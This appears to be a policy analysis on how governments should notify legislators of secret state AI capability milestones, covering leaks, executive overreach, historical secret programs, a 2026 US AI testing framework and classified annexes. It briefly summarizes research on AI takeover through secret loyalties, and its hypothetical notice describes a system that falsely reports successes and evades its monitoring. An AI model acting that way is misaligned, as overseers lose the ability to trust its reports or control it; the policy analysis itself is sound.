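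US officials suspect Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs, and in September 2026 the US government issued an advisory on distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had floated sanctions against developers found to have stolen intellectual property, according to The Next Web, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened "all necessary measures" in reply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accused Alibaba's Qwen team of training on Claude's outputs. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

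Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation has helped. American officials have reason to stress it, because it makes Chinese progress look copied, and Chinese developers have reason to play it down.

A rival that read a notice about a secret state model would probably take longer to match it than rivals have taken to match commercial models, because outsiders could not use the secret model or copy its outputs. As an illustration, suppose that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, halved the time Chinese companies needed to catch up. Their average gap of seven months would then have been 14 without it, and a rival of a secret program would need closer to 14.

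This protection has two gaps. If a state program adapts a commercial model, a rival can distill the commercial version and lack only what the government added. A government that uses its system abroad also exposes some of its outputs. If the system writes code to break into a foreign network, the defenders may recover and study that code, though a few programs are much less useful for distillation than a million answers.

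### What rivals already learn from the market

Defenders of broad notice can object that rivals hardly need a leak when AI companies advertise their progress. If three companies already sell systems that can do a week of research unaided, a rival learns little from the news that a government has one too. On this view, the danger from a leaked notice depends on how far the state program is ahead of commercial systems.

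Suppose a program reaches a milestone before a company announces the same ability, and a leak in between gives rivals early warning. At a leak risk of 9.5% a year, the highest in the earlier worked example, a three-month lead carries a 2.5% chance of a leak before the company's announcement. The average warning is about one day, counting cases with no leak as zero. With a three-year lead, the chance is 26% and the average warning is about five months. A lead 12 times as long produces more than 100 times as much warning on average, because a leak is more likely to happen before the announcement and gives more warning on average when it does.

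So the objection is strong for a program that buys and adapts commercial models, but weak if the program is years ahead. A government could get that far ahead by spending much more than any company, or by pursuing an ability that companies avoid, such as designing weapons. It could also take over the leading labs, which would slow the commercial progress that rivals had been using as a guide. A system that can do AI research unaided could extend its program's lead by speeding up work on its successors, so the objection may fail for the milestone legislators most want to hear about.

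Companies can also hide their progress. Anthropic chose to announce Mythos, but it could have kept quiet about a model it did not intend to release. If companies routinely keep such models secret, a state program could be close to the true frontier and still far ahead of anything its rivals have seen.

The Soviet decree of 1950 illustrates another difficulty with the objection. Soviet scientists had heard since 1945, from spies and a public speech, that a hydrogen bomb might be possible, and their leaders assigned a handful of theorists to the idea. They ordered a full program after an American president committed his government to the weapon. A rival today might likewise watch companies sell ever better systems for years without alarm, then react sharply on learning that the US government had built one for itself.

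## How narrow secrecy lets the executive overreach

The danger of executive overreach is the main reason to tell more people about a state AI program, despite the risks of leaks, theft and a rival's reaction. Overreach means a president, government or agency using a program beyond what the law or the legislature has allowed. Defenders of broad notice argue that overreach is easier to commit and takes longer to end when only a few people know about the program.

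### How the checks fail

Suppose the government's research system is very good at identifying protest organizers from millions of private messages, and the president orders an agency to use it for that. In an ordinary program, many people could challenge the order. Lawyers outside the agency could object that it is illegal. Legislative staff could ask how often the system identifies the wrong person. An appropriations committee could cut the budget, and a legislator whose private objections failed could complain in public.

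People can check the executive's use of a program only if they know about it. If only one lawyer has access, nobody corrects his mistakes. The few legislators who have heard of the system must rely on the officials who want to keep using it, and appropriators can't withhold money from a program they don't know exists. A member who may not repeat what she heard can't campaign against the program. Any abuse then continues until someone inside the program stops it or talks to a reporter.

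Secrecy also makes honest mistakes more likely, because fewer people examine a policy before it goes ahead. Ashley Deeks, the law professor who proposed presidential sign-off for high-risk AI, makes this point in *The Double Black Box* (2025), in a passage that appears in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*. Her example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. She thinks Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such open-ended authority to use force in Vietnam if more officials and members of Congress had known the truth.

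A rough calculation shows how much the number of informed legislators might matter. Suppose each one has an independent 5% chance of noticing a problem and pursuing it. The chance that at least one does is 34% with 8 legislators and 98% with 80. But they all hear the same briefing. If there is a 50% chance that officials leave the problem out of it, the figures fall to 17% and 49%, and adding more legislators cannot raise the chance above 50%. To do better, some legislators must be able to check what officials tell them, which takes staff, documents and time.

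### Fewer people to refuse

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many others to cooperate. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and technicians who might refuse.

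They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty that ordinary tests would miss. Or a small group could have sole use of a system that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. That would give the group the equivalent of thousands of expert advisers who work around the clock and don't leak to the press.

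A capability notice would help most against sole use, because other people would at least learn that the system existed. It would do little about secret loyalties, since the officials writing the notice might not know about them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share information about their capabilities and that governments build technical expertise in both the legislature and the executive.

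The argument is a forecast, and nobody has yet carried out a coup this way. An AI system that plans well still can't occupy a television station without robots or willing soldiers. Its developers might also train it to refuse illegal orders, although whoever controls the training could remove that safeguard. Less dramatic kinds of overreach, such as reading the messages of a president's opponents, are much easier. That used to take a large staff of analysts, and AI systems can now do most of the work.

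People who might refuse an order might also expose it. At Grimes's highest leak rate, a program with 5,000 workers has a 71% chance of a leak each year. If AI let the same program run with 100 people, the chance would be 2.4%. Critics of broad notice would count this as better security, but if the program were breaking the law, Congress could no longer expect to learn about it from the press.

### Systems that officials can't explain

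Deeks's title refers to two kinds of opacity. Secrecy hides a national security program from outsiders, and the AI inside it is hard to understand even for people who have access. In the passage that the Miller Center published, she explains that a government lawyer can ask a human official why he chose a target, but it is much harder to find out which factors an algorithm weighed, or whether a contractor trained it on data that the government should have had a warrant to collect. Engineers then make choices that lawyers and policymakers used to make.

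Officials have misunderstood simpler technology. Deeks recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's (NSA) surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that oversees such surveillance. Many officials interviewed by the staff of a national commission on AI freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Officials could therefore misinform a legislator even when they brief honestly.

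Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, doubts that the usual remedy of reporting to legislators would work well for AI. Laws on covert action and war powers are designed for reporting particular acts, but an AI system that supports commanders may run continuously. She asks whether legislators would need to see simulations or case studies, and whether they and their staff could evaluate them. Reporting milestones would avoid part of this difficulty, because reaching a milestone is a single, dated event. But legislators would not learn from a milestone notice what the system did afterward.

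### Three secret programs

Three American programs from before the current AI boom show which checks failed and what eventually restored them.

| Program | Began | Told in Congress at first | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA warrantless surveillance | October 2001 | Leaders of the two intelligence committees | December 2005, by the press |
| CIA interrogation | August 2002 | Leaders of the two intelligence committees, the next month | September 2006, by the president, after press reports |
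| Iran arms sales | August 1985 | Nobody | November 1986, by a Lebanese magazine |

President George W. Bush authorized the surveillance program on October 4, 2001, allowing the NSA to collect some communications into and out of the United States without the warrants that a 1978 law normally required. At first, a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, assessed the program's legality without the usual review by colleagues. In a 2009 report by inspectors general from five agencies, the Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and found that Yoo's analysis contained, at the least, factual errors about the program.

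The administration later gave more lawyers access to the program, and they found serious legal problems. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the program. Bush renewed it anyway, then changed parts of it after senior officials prepared to resign. Officials inside the executive branch were the ones who constrained the program, and they did so only after more of them were allowed to read about it.

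Legislators were in a weaker position. On July 17, 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the program and then wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to fully evaluate the activities, much less endorse them. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. Most of his colleagues learned of the program when the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request.

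A senator briefed on an AI program would need technical help even more than Rockefeller did, because Rockefeller could at least understand what it meant to intercept a telephone call. To judge a claim that a system "can do AI research unaided", a legislator has to know what problems evaluators gave it, how much help it had and how often it failed.

CIA officers and contractors began waterboarding a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in August 2002. The agency briefed the leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees on its interrogation program that September. It did not brief the rest of the Senate committee until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, according to the committee's 2014 report, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. The report also found that the agency had repeatedly given Congress, the Justice Department and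 the White House inaccurate information. The CIA accepted some of the criticisms but denied that it had deliberately misled anyone.

The secrecy extended to members of the cabinet. CIA records show that Secretary of State Colin Powell was not briefed on the interrogation methods until September 2003, and that the White House had worried about how angry he would be. He might have blocked the methods early on, which was presumably a reason not to tell him.

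Secrecy went furthest with the Iran arms sales, which the administration disclosed to no legislator. In August and September 1985, with Reagan's approval, Israel sent Iran 504 American-made antitank missiles in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. In January 1986 Reagan signed a finding in which he approved direct sales and instructed the CIA's director not to inform Congress. His secretaries of state and defense had opposed the idea. Members of his staff then used some of the profits to support the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had barred intelligence agencies from funding.

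The policy also failed to achieve its own aims. The captors released three hostages over 14 months, but kidnappers in Lebanon seized three more Americans in the fall of 1986. A legislator allowed to question the policy might have asked whether rewarding hostage-takers would encourage more kidnappings.

The arms sales leaked even though Congress was kept out. Iranian officials, Israeli officials and several arms dealers knew about them, and the magazine broke the story 14 months after the sales began. The surveillance program, which a few legislators knew about from the start, stayed out of the press for over four years.

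These cases can't show how often narrow secrecy leads to overreach, because nobody investigates a secret program that stays within the law. Only a handful of legislators knew about the Manhattan Project, yet it built what they had agreed to pay for. Still, in each of the three programs, officials restricted access more than the risk of leaks easily explains. Powell and the Justice Department's other lawyers already handled secrets as sensitive as these.

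### The 2026 framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

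The models belong to companies, but the testing counts here as a state AI program and the threshold as a capability milestone. The order does not require the NSA's director to notify legislators when a model crosses the threshold. It does not require anyone to report anything to Congress, and the word "Congress" does not appear in it. It does provide for sharing the assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

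Under other law, the president still has a general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, though lawyers could argue over whether testing a company's model counts as one. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and O'Brien welcomed the order but warned that it left open how to balance transparency, congressional oversight and security. They also noted that it gave outside evaluators no apparent role in the benchmark, so Congress would have no independent results to compare with the government's.

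Congress did have one regular source of test results, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models. A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was still supposed to test models and share its findings within the government.

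Despite the pause, CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Publishing a rival's weaknesses while withholding results on American models makes sense as security policy, but it doesn't help legislators oversee their own government. By November, the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the administration had renamed the center and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office.

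On June 12, ten days after signing the order, the administration used its power over AI companies far more visibly. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy's lawsuit to make the government release the framework and related records.

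Officials cited an undisclosed national security concern, which they later described as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The department and Anthropic then negotiated in private for 18 days. On June 26 the department let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. Protect Democracy alleges that the government had never before used this export authority to control access to an AI model.

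All this made the coming framework look less voluntary. The order bars using its provisions to create a mandatory licensing system, but a company deciding whether to volunteer would remember that the Commerce Department could take its best models offline in an afternoon.

On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was finished. The benchmark and thresholds are classified and the framework is not, but officials withheld the framework anyway, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). One official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already read a draft and sent in edits, according to a Politico report cited in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies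 that went to Washington on August 4 to review the framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’*).

The companies under review thus saw the rules, while Protect Democracy alleged on September 1 that Congress had not. The risk of espionage hardly seems to justify showing the rules to the companies before Congress. Several large companies with thousands of employees and a history of attracting foreign spies pose a greater risk than an intelligence committee.

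### The senators' letter

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on August 3 (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). They accepted that officials might have had real security concerns in June, but argued that because Congress had delegated the power over exports, the executive had to keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it used that power. They asked nine groups of questions, including which standards make a model a security risk, which officials decide, what laws they rely on and how a company can appeal. They requested an answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

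Warner's signature is the most revealing. He is vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), which makes him one of the Gang of Eight. If the administration had explained its policy even to that group, the smallest it usually briefs, he should have known the answers. But he may have known some of them and signed because he wanted a reply he could discuss.

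No public answer to the letter has emerged. The 30 days ended in early September, and on September 10 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) described a new letter on October 6 from two Democratic senators, asking how far the industry had influenced the framework. The administration may have answered the August letter privately, but a private answer would leave most of Congress uninformed.

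Pressure also came from Republican Senator Ted Budd, who had asked on June 30 for CAISI to publish again "to the extent possible", while agreeing that the NSA had to protect critical systems (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In September, 28 groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to the president. They conceded that the government might need to withhold some parts of the framework but argued that Congress needed full access to write laws on the subject (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

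The lawsuit got little further. By September 15 the government had released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

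Congress's power over money is also weaker here than it might be. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the order's new clearinghouse for software flaws. Without a separate budget item, appropriators can't easily cut the clearinghouse's funding. Congress had another source of influence, because the clearinghouse depended on legal protections for companies that would expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them. But legislators had to decide on the renewal without knowing the terms on which companies took part.

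So far the 2026 case is evidence of weak checks more than of overreach. No court ruling or investigation has established that officials misused the framework, and the legality of the June directive remains in dispute. Senators knew what to ask about because Anthropic's customers noticed within hours that two models had vanished. In a truly secret program, the government could switch its own model to a new purpose without any customer noticing.

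### The executive's reasons

Presidents claim constitutional authority over national security secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the president's power to control access to such information comes from his role as commander in chief and exists apart from any grant by Congress. But the case was about a shipyard worker who lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, not about what legislators may see, and the Court allowed that Congress might specifically provide otherwise. The Constitution also gives Congress powers over spending and the rules for the armed forces.

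After the Iran arms sales became public, a Justice Department opinion of December 1986 interpreted a duty to give Congress "timely" notice as leaving the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to give it. Under that interpretation, a law requiring "timely" notice of AI capability milestones would let a president wait until after he left office. A deadline set in days would be harder to reinterpret, although a president might still call it unconstitutional.

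The constitutional claim is a much stronger reason to withhold the 2026 framework's classified benchmark and threshold than its unclassified rules. A company that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. Neither danger justifies hiding which officials make the decision or how a company can appeal.

The need for speed is a better reason to act before telling legislators than to keep them uninformed. If a flaw in Mythos 5 let foreign users break into computer systems, officials could hardly have waited on June 12 for a committee to meet. But they could have sent the committees two paragraphs the next morning and more during the 18 days of negotiations. In extraordinary circumstances, Gillibrand's own bill on military AI would allow notice up to 48 hours after deployment.

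A Semafor columnist defended the administration on different grounds. He thought critics were wrong to suspect officials of hiding a plan, because officials didn't yet have much of one. Nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and he compared the situation to aviation in the 1920s, decades before regulators and engineers made flying safe. In his view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start in learning what new models can do. He thought that knowledge could help with both hacking and defending against it, and was worth keeping private anyway.

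Officials had some reason not to publish an unfinished framework, because companies could build their plans around provisions that are later dropped. Forlini found it unclear after the August meeting whether the framework was final. But that is a poor reason to exclude legislators, since a draft is easier to change than a finished rule, which is presumably why the companies sent in edits. If officials were unsure how to judge models, Congress had more reason to ask what they were relying on when they shut two models down.

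### Whether informed legislators would act

Legislators who knew about past programs often did not try to stop them, although the defenders assume that legislators who learn of overreach will. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the surveillance program began, told the inspectors general that nobody at the briefings for members of Congress had ever suggested stopping it. There were about 49 briefings by January 2007, 17 of them before the press revealed the program. When the whole Congress debated the surveillance, it passed laws in 2007 and 2008 that authorized much of it. Rockefeller, who had expressed unease in his letter, helped write the 2008 law.

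The leaders briefed on interrogation in 2002 did not stop that program either. Porter Goss, then chairman of the House committee, wrote in 2009 that he and the others had understood what the CIA was doing and had supported it. Nancy Pelosi, who attended the same briefing, said officials had told her the methods were legal but had not told her that interrogators were using waterboarding. After a briefing in February 2003, Jane Harman, Pelosi's successor on the committee, wrote to the CIA's general counsel to ask whether the president had approved the methods and to urge the agency not to destroy videotapes of the interrogations. Writing to the agency was the only way she could object, but it had no effect, and CIA officials destroyed the tapes in 2005.

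Once the full committees knew, Congress acted, but slowly. In early 2008, years after most of the harm was done, it passed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Bush vetoed it. President Obama imposed the same limit by executive order in 2009, and Congress made it law in 2015.

Congress moved much faster over Angola in 1975. A law passed the year before required the president to report covert operations to six committees, so dozens of members learned that the CIA was arming one side in Angola's civil war. On December 19, days after the *New York Times* described the operation, the Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off its funding. A critic of broad notice would point out that many people knew, the secret came out and the operation ended, while someone who thought the operation was a mistake would say the system had worked.

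Partisanship may make notice to legislators less effective, because the majority party, which is often the president's own, controls committee votes and subpoenas. In October 2026 Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, requested a closed briefing on President Trump's own use of AI chatbots, but as members of the minority they could not compel one. They cited reports that Trump had asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

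A shared fear of China may matter as much as party affiliation. Patel notes Deeks's concern that Congress may have little interest in oversight because members of both parties see AI as the key to winning a new cold war. Legislators told that a state program had pulled ahead might be more inclined to increase its budget than to question its legality. The five senators showed the same instinct in their letter, objecting to the June directive partly because, in their view, cutting off American models would help Chinese ones.

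## Splitting the notice into an open summary and a classified annex

In their August 2026 letter, which Senator Schiff's office published, the five senators asked for an unclassified response "with a classified annex if necessary". Many American laws that require reports to Congress use almost the same words. A classified annex is a secret attachment to a report whose main text is public or more widely shared. A capability notice in this form could let critics of broad notice keep the most dangerous details secret while giving defenders a text that every legislator could read. Whether that would satisfy either side depends mostly on whether the capability level appears in the summary or the annex.

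### From drafting to storage

"Classified annex" can mean either secret information that the executive sends to Congress or secret instructions that Congress sends to the executive. A capability notice would have the first kind, and Congress might respond with the second.

Officials at the agency that runs the program would write both the summary and the annex. Using their agency's own classification guide, they would mark each paragraph as unclassified or assign it a level of secrecy. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, officials may not classify information if they significantly doubt that it needs protection, or to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. But nobody in Congress approves the split between summary and annex before the notice arrives.

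An unclassified summary is not necessarily public. The White House's framework for testing AI models was unclassified, and officials withheld it anyway. Legislators who want the public to see the summary would have to require its publication by law.

The committees would keep the annex in a room built to block eavesdropping, where members and cleared staff could read it. The annex would have no legal force, since it would contain only information.

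Each year, staff of the congressional intelligence committees write a classified annex to the intelligence authorization bill, which approves the spy agencies' programs and spending. The law professor Dakota Rudesill explains in Lawfare that such documents cannot become law by themselves, because the president signs only the bill. Congress gives them legal force by adding a sentence to the public statute. Intelligence authorization acts do this for the classified schedule of authorizations, which lists how much each program may spend. Some defense authorization acts of the early 1990s did it for an entire annex, and the Pentagon could then spend money on the programs it covered only on the annex's terms.

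Most of the text in the intelligence annexes has a weaker legal status. In *A Growing Body of Secret Intelligence Law*, written for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Aftergood (2015) said that the classified provisions had the force of law. He relied on a 1977 Senate report, quoted by FAS, which declared that the intelligence committee's first classified report would have the same force as an authorization bill. The top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence objected that this was true only of the schedules, and Aftergood accepted the correction. In FAS's *ODNI*, a committee staff member agreed with the lawyer but called the annexes "binding in practical terms". Agencies have good reason to comply because the same committees will write next year's bill.

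A president can also write an annex for his own officials. In the public text of his October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden told agencies to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. A classified annex covers more sensitive matters, such as countering adversaries' use of AI. The White House decided what went into each part, and Congress had no say.

### A sample notice

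Suppose that a Defense Department system can now carry out AI research without human help. The law sets the milestone at solving 30 of 40 research problems, each of which would take a skilled team a month, and the system has solved 31. The department could divide its notice into three parts:

| Part | Readers | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Open summary | Everyone | "In the first half of the year, a Defense Department system reached the milestone for AI research without human help. Outside evaluators confirmed the result. The department has not used the system in operations." |
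| Committee text (secret) | Members of the intelligence and armed services committees and their cleared staff | "The system solved 31 of 40 problems. In two of its nine failures it reported a success. The department will use it to design a successor, with 15 researchers instead of 60." |
| Annex (top secret and compartmented) | The same members, and staff with the additional access | "The first operational use, planned for March, is to look for flaws in a named country's military network. Evaluators found a way around the system's monitoring, and engineers have not yet fixed it." |

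The committee text would give legislators grounds to act. They could ask why the system had reported two false successes and whether 15 researchers were enough to supervise it. The annex would hold the facts whose disclosure could do the most damage in the next few months.

No part of the notice needs to explain how engineers designed the model and trained the system, or where its computers are. It should describe the kind of test problems but not include the 40 problems themselves, because engineers could train the next system on them and make the test worthless. The deployment notice in Gillibrand's bill, as the U.S. Senate published it, is a reasonable template, since it would cover the testing but not the training.

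Even so, the open summary would alert a rival. Suppose the rival's analysts thought there was a 30% chance that the program had reached some milestone in those six months, and a 60% chance that any such milestone was the one for AI research. They would put the chance that the system could do AI research unaided at 18%. After reading the summary, they would be close to certain, unless they suspected a bluff. Giving a six-month period instead of a date would make the program's pace harder to work out, but would not hide the capability level.

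The department could instead write that a system had reached "one of the milestones listed in the law". The analysts' estimate would then rise from 18% to 60%, so this wording gives only moderate protection when the likely next milestone is common knowledge. A legislator outside the committees could still ask to read the classified annex, or press a committee member to hold a hearing.

Officials could make the summary even vaguer and report every six months that "the program continues to make progress". Rivals would learn nothing from this as long as officials used the same sentence whether or not the system had reached a milestone, but most legislators would also have nothing to act on. They could pass general rules in advance, such as a ban on using any research system on Americans' private messages without a court order, but they would not know when the rules had become urgent.

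Officials would have to be consistent in other ways too. If five summaries named their milestones and the sixth did not, analysts would guess that the sixth was important. Attaching an annex to only some notices would give them a similar clue, so every notice should have one, even if it contains a single line.

An annex can therefore protect the plans and keep the committee text short enough to be useful, but officials must still choose whether to make the capability level public. If the open summary names the milestone, a rival could learn of it, which is what critics of broad notice fear. If the summary leaves it out, only the committees are told the level. The choice matters less when companies already sell systems that are nearly as good.

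### An outside evaluation with most of the evidence removed

The closest real test of this arrangement took place at a company, Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 measuring how much AI was speeding up research. METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, saw internal data and conducted about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

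METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

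Readers could check part of the case. METR published its analysis of an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable calculations gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. A reader with only this evidence could believe that progress had hardly sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

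Anthropic withheld METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, the details of its forecasts and its analysis of bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) especially regretted the omission of the bottleneck analysis. METR had reported no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but readers could not check this finding. A legislator deciding whether to act now or wait a year would want to see that analysis more than the benchmark scores.

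METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Readers could not test that figure either, but they knew it was a guess and that important evidence was missing. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Most classified annexes come with no comparable disclosures about what was withheld.

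A second document, Anthropic's August risk report, shows how an open version can mislead without containing a false sentence. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

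METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is the kind of fact a capability notice is meant to report. Someone who read only the public version would probably have concluded that the models had not crossed it. That version did not fully convey Anthropic's uncertainty, though disclosing it would hardly have helped a competitor. The open part of a capability notice should therefore state how close a result was to the milestone, or at least how confident the evaluators are.

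The comparison with a state program is imperfect, because Anthropic was protecting trade secrets and no legislature received the full report. Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, requested the unredacted version on November 27. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

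Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still give it to his committee in confidence, and asked for a copy, in effect an annex, by December 11. White's letter had cited the information's sensitivity in refusing the committee, but had not explained why the committee could not keep it secret. Officials who run a state program could use the same argument unless the law gave committees a right to the annex.

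### Over-classification and unread annexes

Officials classify too much, and an annex gives them a place to put material that could be public. In 2004 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that perhaps half of all classified information did not need to be secret. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the September 11 attacks, said the same of three-quarters of the classified material he had read. Both figures are impressions rather than measurements, but officials also have an incentive to overclassify. They may lose their careers for revealing a real secret but are seldom punished for classifying a harmless paragraph.

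The usual remedy for overclassification is to require a written reason for each paragraph withheld and have someone audit the reasons. A 2010 law had inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, evaluate their agencies' classification practices twice by 2016. Such audits can catch an official who ignores the rules, but they do much less if the rules themselves are the problem. If a program's classification guide treats every capability level as top secret, an auditor who compares the notice with the guide will find no mistake. Some classification that looks excessive is also justified, because two facts that are harmless separately can together reveal a sensitive one.

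Legislators often don't read the classified documents available to them. Rudesill wrote in Lawfare that the committees invite members to see the annexes in a secure room, but few go. The best-known example involves an intelligence estimate rather than an annex. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorize force against Iraq, the intelligence agencies gave it a classified estimate of more than 90 pages on Iraqi weapons and published a shorter white paper. The Senate intelligence committee later found that the white paper had left out dissents and caveats. The full estimate included them, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past its five-page summary.

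Committees could respond by putting the main doubts on the first page and having a cleared aide take each member through the rest. This would help with a notice about AI, which few members could interpret alone. But more aides would need access, and House members' personal staff can't read a compartmented annex. Moving material from the annex to the committee text would let some of them read it, but would somewhat increase the risk of leaks.

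### Instructions the public can't see

If Congress responded to a capability notice with a classified annex of its own, it might bind the program without telling voters. In a similar case that Aftergood recounts, President Obama suggested in 2013 that the CIA's drone program could move to the Defense Department, and Senator Dianne Feinstein put a classified amendment in a spending bill to discourage the move. Voters could not know what their representatives had approved, and most people with a stake in the policy could not argue against it.

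Public laws referred to such documents much more often in the years before 2015, according to the abstract of Rudesill's study that beSpacific reproduces. He suggested in Lawfare that Congress might have been writing narrower references and therefore more of them. Outsiders do not know the length of the secret provisions or how long they stay in force.

In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), Rudesill proposed that the government announce each new piece of secret law, that Congress see all of it, and that it expire or become public after, say, four years. For a secret AI program, the announcement could give rivals a clue. If Congress announced a new secret provision on AI a month after a closed hearing, a rival would suspect that something had happened. An expiry date is less likely to reveal anything, though a busy Congress might renew dozens of provisions at once without reading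 them.

Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, would add a statute limiting secret law and have courts apply a clear statement rule, presuming against such law unless Congress had clearly authorized it. Few cases would reach the courts, however, because people seldom sue over a provision they have never heard of.

### Who reviews the division

The executive decides what goes in the summary and what goes in the annex, which makes the other problems harder to fix. Gillibrand's bill would largely preserve that control for incident reports. The secretary of defense would set the procedures for protecting classified information in the reports, and nothing in that section of the bill would require disclosure "in a manner inconsistent with" its protection.

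A stricter law could specify in advance what goes in each part. It might require the open part to name the milestone, or the committee text to include test results and planned uses. Officials would then have less room to hide an embarrassing result in the annex. But legislators can't foresee every case, and a president could still claim a constitutional power to withhold what the law required him to publish.

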